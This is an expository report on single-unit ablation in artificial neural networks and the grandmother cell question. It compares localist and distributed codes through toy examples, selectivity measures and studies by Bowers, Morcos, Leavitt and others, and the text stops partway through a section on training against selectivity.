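# Single-Unit Ablation and the Grandmother Cell Question in Artificial Neural Networks

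## Units, codes and lesions

In single-unit ablation, a researcher silences one internal unit of a trained neural network, leaves the rest alone, and measures what the network can no longer recognise. The results are weaker evidence of how the network stores concepts than they seem. If an image classifier loses only the ability to recognise school buses, that does not prove that the silenced unit was where the network stored "school bus". Nor does unchanged accuracy prove that the network spreads each concept over many units, with no single unit being essential.

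Neuroscientists had the same argument first. A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical neuron that represents one specific, complex thing, such as your grandmother, and nothing else. It would respond to her whether you saw her from the front, from behind or in an old photograph. It is hard to settle whether brains contain such cells, partly because nobody can record from every neuron in a brain or cleanly remove a chosen one. Researchers can easily do both in an artificial network, but have difficulty working out what the results mean.

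### Units and how to remove them

An artificial neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a row of units. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. A unit in a later layer multiplies each value it receives by a weight (a number set during training), adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation for that input. In many networks, the function keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. Weights can be negative, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as one unit inhibiting another.

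The last layer of a classifier has one output unit for each class, or label the network can choose, such as "school bus" or "beagle". Designers assign each output unit to a single class, so the debate is about the hidden units between the input and the output, which acquire their roles during training.

The definition of a unit depends on the kind of network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, define a unit as a single neuron in a plain network and as a whole feature map in a convolutional one. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of the image, and the feature map is the grid of that filter's responses. Silencing one position would leave the same detector active everywhere else, so ablation has to silence the whole map. For language models, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends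 and Grandmothers in Silico*, define a neuron as a pair of vectors. One detects a pattern in the model's running internal state, and the other writes something back into that state. The neuron's activation sets how strongly it writes.

To ablate a unit (or "lesion" it, in the older vocabulary) is to fix its activation at a constant, whatever the input, while leaving the network's weights unchanged. The constant is zero in zero ablation and the unit's average activation over some set of inputs in mean ablation. If a unit's activations on four images are 0, 0, 0 and 4, zero ablation replaces them with four zeros, and mean ablation over those images replaces them with four ones. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean ablation removes what varies from input to input and keeps what is constant, while zero is an arbitrary point that may lie far from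 anything the network normally produces. The choice of constant can change how much damage an experiment finds.

How large the damage looks also depends on how it is measured. With 1,000 equally common classes, a network that loses one class completely loses at most 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy, which is easy to miss. The class accuracy drop, meaning the fall in accuracy on that class alone, would be up to 100 percentage points for the same lesion.

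### The surgeon and the mother cells

The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed a serious version of the grandmother cell in 1967, before the joke about it. He suggested that the brain contains "gnostic" units, single neurons that respond to complex things such as faces, hands or places. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the idea to three sources. Recordings from the visual system had shown that cells become more selective at each stage of processing. Monkeys with damage to the inferior temporal cortex had trouble telling visual objects apart. Some people with brain damage could see well but could not recognise, for example, faces. Konorski expected gnostic units of the same type to be grouped together in "gnostic fields", and predicted that destroying a field would eliminate recognition of one category.

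The term "grandmother cell" came from a tall tale that Jerry Lettvin told to students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a great but unknown neurosurgeon, Akakhi Akakhievitch, finds about 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, "whether animate or stuffed", from any side, in photograph or caricature. He destroys all of these cells in Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Portnoy still understands what a mother is, but he has lost any notion of his own. He remembers the blintzes on Thursday nights but has no idea who cooked them. Encouraged by this result, the surgeon moves on to grandmother cells.

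The surgeon in the joke removes thousands of cells, since removing one would presumably have done nothing. Gross's definition allows many grandmother cells with the same response properties for one grandmother, so a person could lose one or two of them without losing the percept.

The story is also ambiguous, because the cells respond to *a* mother but Portnoy loses the concept of *his* mother. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, finds the same ambiguity in the scientific literature, where authors did not always distinguish a cell for one individual from a cell for a category. Barwich also objects to treating Konorski's units and Lettvin's cells as the same idea, whereas Gross calls them virtually identical. The term remained mostly a straw man in textbooks, though recordings from single neurons in human patients later revived it.

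### Local, distributed and sparse codes

The psychologists and computer scientists who revived neural networks in the 1980s needed more exact terms. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call a representation local when the network uses one computing element for each entity. Most later authors call this "localist", as does this report. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities. You can interpret a localist unit by itself, but you can learn little from a unit in a distributed code without knowing what the other units are doing.

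*Sparse Coding in the Primate Cortex* (Földiák, 2002) uses a computer to illustrate the difference between local and dense distributed codes. The keyboard, if you ignore Shift and Control, is a local code because each key stands for one letter. The ASCII code inside the computer is a dense distributed code, in which each character is a string of bits and about half of them are on at a time. In a sparse code, which lies between the two, only a small share of the units is active for any one item, though each unit may help represent several items.

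The usual reason to move away from a local code is capacity. In a local code, a hundred on-off units can represent a hundred things. If any five of them can be active together, there are about 75 million patterns, and if any combination can be active, there are 2^100. But dense codes suffer from interference, because learning something new about one item disturbs the others that share its units. Földiák thinks the brain uses a sparse code as a compromise. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow had proposed something similar in 1972, with a small number of "cardinal" cells representing each percept. He chose the name in contrast to William James's "pontifical" cell, since cardinals rank below the pope and there are more of them.

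Foldiak and Endres (2008) state in *Sparse coding* that several neurons may encode the same item in a local code, but no neuron may help encode more than one item. Plaut and McClelland (2010), who oppose localist theories, also note in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* that most such theories assume redundant copies of each dedicated unit.

A code is localist or distributed only relative to a particular set of entities. Plaut and McClelland illustrate this with a 1981 model of reading that has a layer of letter units below a layer of word units. The letter layer is localist for letters but distributed for words, because "time" activates several letter units and each of those is also used for many other words.

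### Measuring selectivity

To put a number on how much a unit prefers one class, Morcos and colleagues adapted an index from systems neuroscience. Take the unit's mean activation for each class. Call the highest of these μ_max, and call the mean activation across all the other classes μ_rest. Then

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit whose activation averages 2.0 on school buses and 0.5 on everything else scores (2.0 − 0.5) / (2.0 + 0.5) = 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6. A score of 0 means the unit has the same average for every class, and 1 means it is active for only one class. Morcos and colleagues admit that the index is an imperfect measure of information, because a unit that carries a little information about every class gets a low score. The index also measures only a unit's responses, so a unit could score 1 even if all its outgoing weights were zero and it had no effect on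 anything.

### Four claims under one name

That last case shows why "this unit is the grandmother cell for X" is ambiguous. It can mean that the unit responds only to X (selectivity), that the network loses X without the unit (necessity), that activating the unit is enough to evoke X (sufficiency), or that the unit contributes to nothing else (exclusivity). These claims need different experiments, and published definitions of a grandmother cell differ in which claim they use.

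Gross defines a grandmother cell by what it responds to. *Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge* defines it as a cell or small cluster whose loss would leave you unable to recognise your grandmother. In a passage that *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers requires a localist unit to code for one familiar thing and not contribute directly to representing anything else. A grandmother cell with redundant copies meets Gross's definition but not the one based on loss, because you could lose that one cell and still recognise your grandmother.

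A unit can respond to something without coding for it. In the 1981 reading model, the input "blur" also partly activates the unit for "blue" because the words look alike. Bowers relies on this distinction, but Plaut and McClelland reply, with some justice, that he never defines "codes for". Their best guess is that it refers to where the knowledge is stored in the connections. On that reading, the model's word layer is localist, because deleting the one unit for "time" removes that word from the model.

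Ablating a unit can show that it is specific to one class only if the effect on other classes is also measured. The retina is necessary for recognising your grandmother, but also for recognising everything else you see. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a similar problem in language models. They identified the attention heads and processing blocks that mattered most for each of six tasks, then removed them. The parts found by one of their two methods were important but not specific to their task, since removing a task's own set lowered performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing the sets for other tasks.

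Testing whether a unit is sufficient for a behaviour requires switching it on rather than ablating it. Yona and colleagues run both kinds of test. They suppress a neuron to see whether facts about one person disappear. Separately, they replace the person's name with an X, switch the neuron on at that position, and see whether the facts come back. A unit can pass the second kind of test and fail the first because, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains, a component may be enough to restore a behaviour but unnecessary for it if another component does the same job.

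### A toy network

A network small enough to check by hand illustrates this. It has four classes, A to D, and each class produces a fixed pattern of ones and zeros across the hidden units. The output stage stores each pattern as a template. When the network receives an input, the output stage counts the units that are active in both the current pattern and each template, then picks the class with the highest count, with a tie treated as a failure.

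Start with four units, one per class: A is 1000, B is 0100, C is 0010, D is 0001. Ablate the first unit to zero and A produces 0000, which matches every template equally badly. A is lost, and B, C and D are untouched. The same goes for the other three units, so each ablation costs exactly one class. All four claims hold for every unit. (Even here the replacement value matters: set the first unit to its mean of 0.25 and A still wins, by default.)

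If each class has two identical units, so that A is 11000000, B is 00110000 and so on, ablating any one unit causes no loss, because its class still has a match of 1 against 0 for the rest. Every unit is still perfectly selective, and the code is as localist as before. Földiák gives an engineering example, in which duplicating a unit that is 99% reliable makes the pair 99.99% reliable if failures are independent. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes the same point with an OR gate. If C fires when either input A or input B does, knocking out just one input shows no effect.

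Removing useful neurons can also have little effect in real networks. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) identifies neurons in BERT, an older language model, that help a simple classifier tell machine-written text from human text. Mean-ablating the whole selected set, 53 to 92 neurons out of 9,216, lowered accuracy by 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points for five of the six text generators, while removing random neurons lowered it by 0.00 to 0.06. Accuracy fell clearly only for the sixth generator, by about 1.06 points. The study attributes the small drops for the other five to thousands of remaining neurons that carry overlapping information.

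A null result from ablating one unit does not refute a localist code, because a spare may have taken over. One remedy is to remove components in combination. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tries to find backup components in GPT-2 small, meaning those that take over when another fails. Ranking components by single ablations scores between 0.60 and 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by joint removal scores 0.94 or better.

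The opposite mistake needs a distributed code. Take six units and these patterns:

- A = 111000
- B = 100110
- C = 010101
- D = 001011

Each class uses three units, each unit serves two classes, and any two classes share exactly one unit, so no unit represents a class by itself. Every unit has a selectivity index of 0.5, because its mean activation is 1 for its best class and 1/3 across the other three. Ablating any single unit lowers the match for the two classes that use it from 3 to 2, but no other class scores above 1. The code therefore still identifies every class correctly, as the duplicated localist code does.

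Then remove units 1 and 2 together. The matches come out like this:

| Input | Match with A | Match with B | Match with C | Match with D | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | A ties with D |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | correct |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | correct |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | correct |

The network has lost class A and kept every other class. Unit 1 contributes as much to B as to A, and unit 2 contributes as much to C as to A, but someone who saw only this table might well conclude that the two units are A cells. This pair is typical. Of the 15 possible pairs, removing any one of 12 eliminates exactly one class, and removing any of the other three eliminates none.

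Ablating a single unit can also cause a loss confined to one class. If unit 1 had died during training and gave zero for every input, the network would still classify all four classes correctly. Ablating unit 2 alone would then make it fail on A but not on B, C or D, even though unit 2 responds equally strongly to A and C. A class-specific loss therefore does not prove a localist code. Activating units would have been more informative in this case, because activating unit 2 alone produces a tie between A and C, whereas activating one unit from the duplicated localist code is enough to make the network choose that unit's class.

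## The case for localist codes: one unit can stand for one thing

Localists believe that some units in brains and trained networks each stand for one thing. Their case starts with the "neuron doctrine", which Barlow set out as five dogmas in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972). The first is that anyone who wants to understand a nervous system should study the interactions between single cells, not anything coarser or finer. The second is that the senses represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible, which supports sparse codes more than strictly local ones.

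In 2000 the psychologist Mike Page published a "localist manifesto" for psychological models, when many modellers thought localist units were unnecessary, partly because the usual training methods did not seem to produce them. Bowers argued for localist codes in the brain in 2009, using the strict definition of a unit that codes for one familiar thing and does not contribute directly to coding anything else. Asim Roy's *An extension of the localist representation theory* treats grandmother cells as a special kind of localist cell and argues that they save work, because other parts of the brain can use one summary signal instead of repeatedly decoding the same pattern of activity. Roy also counts cells that code for whole categories, such as animals or houses, as grandmother cells, which makes grandmother cells much easier to find.

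### Copies and partial responses

Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, say that any biologically plausible grandmother cell theory needs spare copies of each cell, like those in the duplicated toy code. This is reasonable, but if a lesion with no effect never counts against the theory, single lesions can only support it, and the theory must be judged mostly on selectivity.

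Localists also allow partial responses, like that of the "blue" unit to "blur". *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (Bowers, 2017) shows how common these are in a larger reading model, which has one unit for each of about 30,000 words. A typical word unit responds to about 50 words. The DOG unit, for example, also responds somewhat to LOG, FOG and JOG. Critics of grandmother cells had estimated that the most selective neurons recorded in human patients would respond to 50 to 150 people or objects, if there were time to test enough pictures. Bowers concludes that such neurons could still be localist, but a sparse distributed code would produce similar numbers, so the count does not favour either side.

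### The superposition catastrophe

Localists also have a positive argument, about networks that must hold several things at once. Suppose four units represent four words with the patterns A = 1100, B = 0011, C = 1010 and D = 0101. To hold two words, the network turns on every unit that is on in either pattern. The table compares the result with that of a code that has one unit per word.

| Words held | Distributed code | One unit per word |
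|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1111 | 1100 |
| C and D | 1111 | 0011 |
| A and C | 1110 | 1010 |
| A and D | 1101 | 1001 |
| B and C | 1011 | 0110 |
| B and D | 0111 | 0101 |

In the distributed code, A and B together produce the same pattern as C and D together, so no later layer can recover which pair was present. Psychologists call this the superposition catastrophe. (In current research on language models, "superposition" instead means storing more features than there are units.) The distributed code also can't distinguish one set of three words from another, because every trio turns on all four units. The code with one unit per word produces a different pattern for every combination of words.

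The number of items a network can represent at once before their combined pattern becomes ambiguous depends on the code. The six-unit distributed code in the earlier toy network can handle any pair, because each pair leaves a different unit inactive, but it fails with three items. Adding activations instead of just switching units on also helps. A, B and C then give 2121, which no other trio does, though A and B together still give the same pattern as C and D.

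Even when each unit has a clear meaning, a network's activity can still be ambiguous. *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021) repeats an example from the neural network pioneer Frank Rosenblatt. One unit detects triangles, one detects squares, one detects a shape at the top and one detects a shape at the bottom. If all four are on, the picture could be a triangle above a square or a square above a triangle. To tell these apart, the network needs units for combinations, such as "triangle at the top". Ten shapes and ten positions take 20 units if they are coded separately, but 100 if each combination has its own unit.

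Networks can also avoid the problem by activating only one pattern at a time. Bowers and colleagues mention memory models that store items in connection weights, and a proposal for networks that switch rapidly from one item to the next.

### Networks that remember lists of words

In 2006 the psychologists Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut built a recurrent network that could repeat a list of letters. A recurrent network's hidden layer receives its own previous activations along with each new input, so it can retain earlier items. Botvinick and Plaut argued that their network used distributed codes and resolved ambiguous blends by favouring the sequences most likely given its training.

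Bowers and three colleagues adapted this network for *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014). They presented a list of three-letter words one at a time, then required the network to switch on the output units for all the words together, in no particular order. According to Martin, the network had 200 hidden units and one output unit per word. The words came from an invented alphabet of 30 letters, ten for each position, which allows 1,000 words. One simulation used a vocabulary of 30 words and another used 300. Each network trained on lists of a single length, either one, three, five or seven words.

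The researchers used jitterplots to look for localist units. A jitterplot charts one hidden unit, with a point for each word. The unit's activation sets the point's horizontal position, and the vertical position is arbitrary, chosen to keep points from overlapping. If a unit detects "n" perfectly, the words that contain "n" form one cloud and all other words form another, with a gap between them. The selectivity score is the width of that gap, which is the lowest activation for any word with the letter minus the highest for any word without it. The 2014 study called a unit localist if its score was more than 0.5.

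This test is far stricter than the class selectivity index, which compares averages. For example, a unit with an activation of 0.9 for the 100 words that contain "k" and 0.1 for the other 900 scores 0.8 on both measures. If its activation for just one of the other words rises to 0.95, the index still rounds to 0.80, but the gap score falls to −0.05.

With the 30-word vocabulary, many units passed this test for a single word, and longer lists produced more of them. The condition with the most such units used seven-word lists, and an average of 21 of the 30 words had their own unit. With 300 words, there were more words than hidden units, and letter units appeared instead of word units. Networks trained on single words had no letter units, while those trained on three-word lists had an average of six, and those trained on five- or seven-word lists had 28. That fits the prediction well, though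 the networks recalled only about 20% of the seven-word lists correctly.

Letter units cannot be the whole solution, however. "Ban" and "cop" contain the same letters in the same positions as "bop" and "can", so a network that stored only the letters could not distinguish the two pairs. The hidden layer must also encode which letters belong to the same word.

In their next study, Bowers and colleagues required a similar network, again with 200 hidden units, to recall the words in order. They also tested it on words it had never seen. Each letter now had its own input unit and output unit.

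| Training | Vocabulary | Recall of new words | Hidden units with a gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 30 | 81% | 0 |
| One word at a time | 300 | 100% | 0 |
| Lists of up to nine words | 30 | Almost none | 0 |
| Lists of up to nine words | 300 | Nearly as good as for familiar words | 14 |

The networks that trained on single words developed no letter units, even though they also had a separate input and output unit for each letter, so this coding alone does not explain the letter units. When the researchers repeated all four conditions five times, only lists from the large vocabulary produced localist units, with an average of 12.4 per network.

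The researchers propose that a network with only 30 words can resolve an ambiguous blend by guessing the familiar words that fit it best, but this bias toward familiar words makes it fail on new ones. With 300 words, too many familiar combinations fit each blend for guessing to work, so the network learns letter units instead. These also work for new words, which use the same letters. The result was surprising because many psychologists had assumed that distributed codes are what allow networks to cope with new items.

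Two checks support this explanation. The researchers rebuilt three earlier memory networks, two of which could handle new items. They correctly predicted that only those two would contain localist units, and found 18 in one and 12 in the other by the 0.5 standard. They also made the single-word task harder by shrinking the hidden layer to as few as 10 units, which raised the training needed to 10 million trials. No localist units appeared, so difficulty alone does not produce them.

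The two studies do not fully agree. Lists from a 30-word vocabulary produced many word units in 2014 but no localist units in the later study. This may be because the later network had to output letters in order instead of switching on one unit per word. Whatever the reason, a network can hold several items at once without localist units, as long as the vocabulary is small.

### Silencing the letter units

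The 2014 study showed that units were selective but not that the selective units did anything, which is a common complaint about this work. In the later study, Bowers and colleagues did lesion single units. They took the network trained on lists from the large vocabulary and silenced, one at a time, the 33 units with a gap of more than 0.1 in either direction. After each lesion, they tested the network on all 1,000 words, each presented alone.

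Twenty-nine of the units were active for their letter. Silencing one of these made the network fail on an average of 25% of the words containing that letter, and on 1% or fewer of the words without it. The damage was specific to that letter and surprisingly large for the loss of one unit in 200.

But selectivity was a poor guide to which units mattered. Of the two units that detected "i", silencing the one with a gap of 0.42 made the network fail on every word with an "i", while silencing the one with a nearly perfect gap of 0.99 had no effect. The published figures, averaged by group, also count against the localist view. Silencing one of the 14 units with gaps of 0.5 or more made the network fail on an average of 16% of the relevant words, compared with 33% for the 15 less selective units.

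Eight lesions had no effect. Duplicate detectors explain four of these cases, because another unit detected the same letter. In the other four, for "j", "n", "x" and "z", the silenced unit was the only detector the researchers had found. They accept that the network probably had a distributed code for "x" as well as the localist unit. Martin goes further and interprets the partial losses as a sign that the selective units were only ever parts of distributed codes. On these numbers, units whose loss had no effect, like the one for "x", fit Martin's reading better, while the first "i" unit fits the localist one.

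The other four units were active for everything *except* one letter. For two of them, silencing the unit made the network fail on almost every word without that letter. Silencing the "anything but v" unit, for example, made it fail on 97% of words without a v. These are not localist units by Bowers's definition, yet they were among the most important single units in the network.

### An attempt to repeat the result

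Martin, who worked with Bowers at Bristol, tried to reproduce the 2014 findings with newer software and could not. Forty networks, covering both vocabularies and all four list lengths, contained no unit with a gap above 0.5. The largest gaps were 0.26 for a word and 0.17 for a letter. Starting from larger random weights, as the original study had done, raised them to 0.47 and 0.41. Longer lists did not produce more selective units in either case.

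Martin then tried LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that is better at retaining information. They recalled 98% of the seven-word lists from the large vocabulary, far more than the original networks. In that condition they had no units selective for words or letters, even by a much looser standard, so localist units are not necessary for this task.

Martin also measured untrained networks and found about as many selective units as in trained networks with the same kind of starting weights. One unit in an untrained network had a gap of 0.498 for a word, just short of the localist threshold. Some apparent selectivity is therefore due to chance, at least with a small vocabulary.

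Chance does not explain the original letter units, though. Each letter occurs in 30 of the 300 words in the vocabulary, and Martin puts the probability that a unit's 30 most active words would all share a given letter by chance at around 10^−41. The replication was also not exact, because networks with the original settings failed to learn the task in the new software. Most likely, localist units are one solution that training sometimes produces, depending on details such as the starting weights and the training algorithm.

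### Networks that see one thing at a time

Most image classifiers are feed-forward networks, in which activity passes once from input to output, and they process one picture at a time. The superposition argument therefore gives no reason to expect localist units in them, but *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations* (Gale, Martin and Bowers, 2018) found some.

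Their inputs were strings of 500 bits in ten classes, usually with 50 examples per class. Each class had its own block of 50 bits, which were ones in every member of the class, while the remaining bits were random. The networks had a single hidden layer and learned to produce a different 50-bit pattern for each class. A hidden unit counted as localist if the gap between one class and all the others was more than 0.05, a much lower bar than in the recurrent studies. Usually between 0 and 10% of the hidden units passed. The researchers then varied the conditions:

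| Change | Effect on the number of localist units |
|---|---|
| Larger hidden layer | Rose to a peak at about 1,000 units, then fell |
| Fewer examples per class | Rose |
| Fewer ones among the random bits | Rose sharply at the lowest setting |
| ReLU units (negative sums become zero) instead of sigmoid units (outputs between 0 and 1) | Generally rose slightly |
| One output unit per class | Fell to very few |
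| Turning some of the shared block to zeros at random | Fell, reaching zero at about 40% |
| 90% dropout during training | Rose from an average of 18 to 74 |

Dropout silences a random share of the units at each training step, so it is a kind of repeated lesion. Gale and colleagues suggest that localist units partly protect against it. With 20% dropout, a fully distributed code loses a fifth of its information at every step, whereas a localist unit is untouched 80% of the time, and copies can replace it when it is silenced. The argument is weaker at 90% dropout, where the effect was largest. If 74 localist units are spread evenly over ten classes, each class has about seven, and all seven would be silent together in nearly half of the training steps. The network must therefore still have relied heavily on the rest of the hidden layer.

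The shared block matters most for judging these results. It gives the network a shortcut, because any hidden unit that responds to the block is automatically a perfect detector for the class. The localist units disappeared as the researchers degraded the block. Martin found something similar with other artificial data: units were more selective when members of a class resembled each other and differed from everything else. Photographs of school buses have no set of pixels in common, although a network's later layers may compute features that come closer to being shared by all of them.

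In a less artificial example, Ivan Vankov and Bowers trained a network to recognise faces, using several photographs of each person. Bowers reports that 16 of the network's 500 hidden units responded selectively to one person.

### Larger networks

All of these networks are tiny by modern standards, and most of their data was artificial. Quoc Le and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence from a large network in 2012. They trained a network with about a billion connections on ten million frames from YouTube videos, without labels. They tested single units as classifiers by choosing a threshold and counting an image as a face if the unit's activation exceeded it. The best unit correctly classified about 82% of a mixed set of faces and other images, compared with 65% for answering "not a face" every time. The best unit for cats reached about 75%.

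These units are impressive because the network developed them without labels for faces or cats. But a detector that misclassifies one image in five would fail the jitterplot test badly, and the threshold test measures only selectivity, not whether the network's performance depends on the unit.

The feed-forward experiments also suggest that image classifiers are unlikely to contain localist units. They have one output unit per class, the arrangement that nearly eliminated localist units in the small networks, and Gale and colleagues predicted that the layer just before the output would be especially unlikely to contain them. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied the strict test to well-known image classifiers in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* and found nothing close to the letter and word units of the recurrent networks. The best candidates for localist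 units in large networks are now in language models, where Yona and colleagues found neurons tied to individual people.

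## The case for distributed codes: no single unit is needed

Supporters of distributed codes expect that removing any one unit will do little harm to a network's performance. Hinton and colleagues made the classic argument for this in 1986 and tested it by removing single units from a small network. Since 2018, researchers have run much larger tests on image classifiers, first by removing selective units and then by training networks not to develop them.

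### The argument from 1986

Distributed codes have far greater capacity than local ones, but a network with more units than items to represent could use a local code. The rest of the argument is therefore about how sharing units between items helps a network learn.

One benefit of a distributed code is generalisation. If you learn that chimpanzees like onions, you will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. In a distributed code, the patterns for "chimpanzee" and "gorilla" overlap, so changing the connections from one pattern also affects the other. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, it corrects the connections from the units that all apes share, while the connections from the units that distinguish chimpanzees still encode the liking for onions. A local code needs an extra mechanism to generalise this way, such as activation that spreads from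 the chimpanzee unit to the units for similar animals. Hinton and colleagues admit that once a local code has such a mechanism, it is hard to distinguish clearly between the two kinds of code.

Sharing also makes it easier to add a concept. In a local code, the network has to find a spare unit that already has suitable connections. If a million units each connect at random to 10,000 others, the chance that any of them connects to all six units in a particular set is one in a million. A distributed code avoids this search because the network can create a new pattern by slightly adjusting many existing connections.

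A distributed code can be more precise when each unit responds to more things. Suppose each unit responds whenever a dot falls inside its own circular zone, and the zones overlap. The set of active units changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a zone, and a path across the surface crosses more edges if the zones are larger. For n zones of radius r in a space of k dimensions, the accuracy of the code is proportional to n × r^(k−1). Doubling the radius therefore doubles the accuracy on a flat surface and multiplies it by 32 in six dimensions. If there are several dots, this works only when they are far apart, because the pattern becomes ambiguous when several fall in the same zone, as in the superposition catastrophe.

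The hardest case for a distributed code is an arbitrary mapping, such as the one from spelling to meaning. "Cat" and "cot" look alike but mean unrelated things, so one unit per word seems the natural solution. Hinton and colleagues instead consider units that each respond to a whole set of words. An active unit supports every feature of meaning that any word in its set has, and a feature switches on only if all the active units support it. When the network reads "cat", every active unit has "cat" in its set, so all the right features switch on. A wrong feature switches on only if every active unit also has some other word with that feature in its set. The probability of this is

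f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u

where p is the share of words that have the feature, w is the number of words in each unit's set, and u is the number of units that each word activates. If p is 0.01, w is 80 and u is 40, then f is about 3.5 × 10^−11, and the network needs only half as many of these units as there are words.

Hinton and colleagues trained a small network of this type on 20 words. Its middle layer had 20 units, enough for one per word, but training produced units that each helped to represent many words. The intact network gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. With one middle unit missing, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, typically spread over several words. If each word had its own unit, removing one unit would have eliminated one of the 20 words and caused about 500 errors in 10,000 tests. In 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced the exact meaning of a different word.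 Hinton and colleagues compare this with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, in which someone might read PEACH as APRICOT.

They also added noise to every connection of the middle units, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. The network then relearned the words much faster than it had first learned them, and accuracy improved even on words left out of the retraining. This happened because each connection helps to store many words, so retraining on some of them removes noise that affects the others. A network with a separate unit for each word would not recover in this way. Relearning therefore distinguishes the two kinds of code better than single lesions do, because a localist code with spare copies can also survive a single lesion.

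Spare copies also complicate Földiák's comparison of codes, which gives local codes no fault tolerance because it assumes one unit per item. The comparison gives dense codes very high fault tolerance, but Földiák also notes that they learn slowly and can hold only one item at a time. Hinton and colleagues avoid the one-item limit by using separate groups of units for separate roles. For "chimpanzees like onions", one group represents who does the liking and another represents what they like.

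### Networks that memorise

Morcos and colleagues studied far larger networks at DeepMind. One of them, Matthew Botvinick, had earlier argued that networks could remember lists with distributed codes. The group wanted to know how a network that has learned real patterns differs from one that has memorised its training data. Memorising takes more information, so they expected it to occupy more of a network's units, making the removal of a random unit more likely to harm the network's performance.

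They used three networks:

- a plain network with two hidden layers, trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits
- an 11-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes
- ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, trained on the photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes

To force some networks to memorise, the researchers shuffled part or all of the labels in the training data. After training, they fixed more and more units at zero, in ten different random orders, and tracked accuracy on the training images. They removed units from every layer of the MNIST network, but only feature maps in the last three layers of the other two. (They chose zero because fixing feature maps at their average did more damage in the CIFAR-10 networks.)

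Networks with shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner in all three cases, although the order did not always match the share of labels that the researchers had shuffled. The same difference appeared among networks with correct labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of identical design on CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. In another set of 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two orderings match perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

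Spare copies of the same information could explain some of this robustness, and an experiment with dropout tested that possibility. A network that memorises can become robust to dropout by copying information to other units, but dropout does not encourage more copies than its rate requires. As this predicts, networks trained on MNIST with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout lost little accuracy until the share of removed units reached the dropout rate, whether their labels were correct or random. Past that point, the networks trained on random labels lost accuracy much sooner than those trained on correct labels.

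Networks that generalise well therefore seem to depend less on any single unit. But these experiments removed units at random, so they don't show whether the selective units matter more than the rest.

### Selectivity as a guide to damage

Morcos and colleagues next examined selectivity, starting with batch normalisation. This common technique rescales a unit's activations during training to keep their average and spread standard. The technique made CIFAR-10 networks more robust to ablation and lowered the class selectivity of their feature maps. But it raised the mutual information between each map and the classes, which measures how much the map's activation reveals about which class is present. Each map therefore carried more information, but spread it over more classes.

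They then removed units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with the resulting rise in error on new images. If the network depends mostly on selective units, removing a more selective unit should increase the error more.

| Network | Rank correlation between selectivity and damage |
|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, MNIST | 0.095 |
| 11 layers, CIFAR-10 | −0.428 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | No figure given; selective maps mattered no more than others |

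On MNIST, the relationship between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was barely detectable, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. On CIFAR-10, the less selective maps were more important. Pooling the layers accounts for some of this negative correlation, because later layers are more selective and lesions to them do less damage. However, analysing each layer separately still showed a negative relationship in the early layers, though none in the later ones. Mutual information predicted damage no better than selectivity did.

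Bowers and colleagues had similarly found that the cleanest letter detectors in their memory network were not the most important ones. Morcos and colleagues went further and suggested that highly selective units may harm performance. If so, the popular practice of explaining a network by its most selective units could be misleading. But Morcos and colleagues tested only selectivity for whole classes, and they averaged the damage over all classes, which can hide a large loss in one of them.

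Other researchers have mostly confirmed the result for single units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, report that Kanda and colleagues replicated it. Amjad and colleagues did too, but their cumulative ablations suggested that selectivity was beneficial, perhaps because several units shared each function.

### Training networks against selectivity

Ablation can show what happens when a trained network loses a selective unit, but not whether the network had to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training itself. A classifier normally learns by reducing its cross-entropy, an error score that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. They added a second term:

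loss = −Σ y_c log(ŷ_c) − α × μ_SI

The first term is the cross-entropy, where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the probability the network gives to class c. In the second term, μ_SI is the network's average class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos averaged the index within each layer and then across layers, so that the larger layers near the output would not dominate the average. They left out the output layer because it has to be selective.

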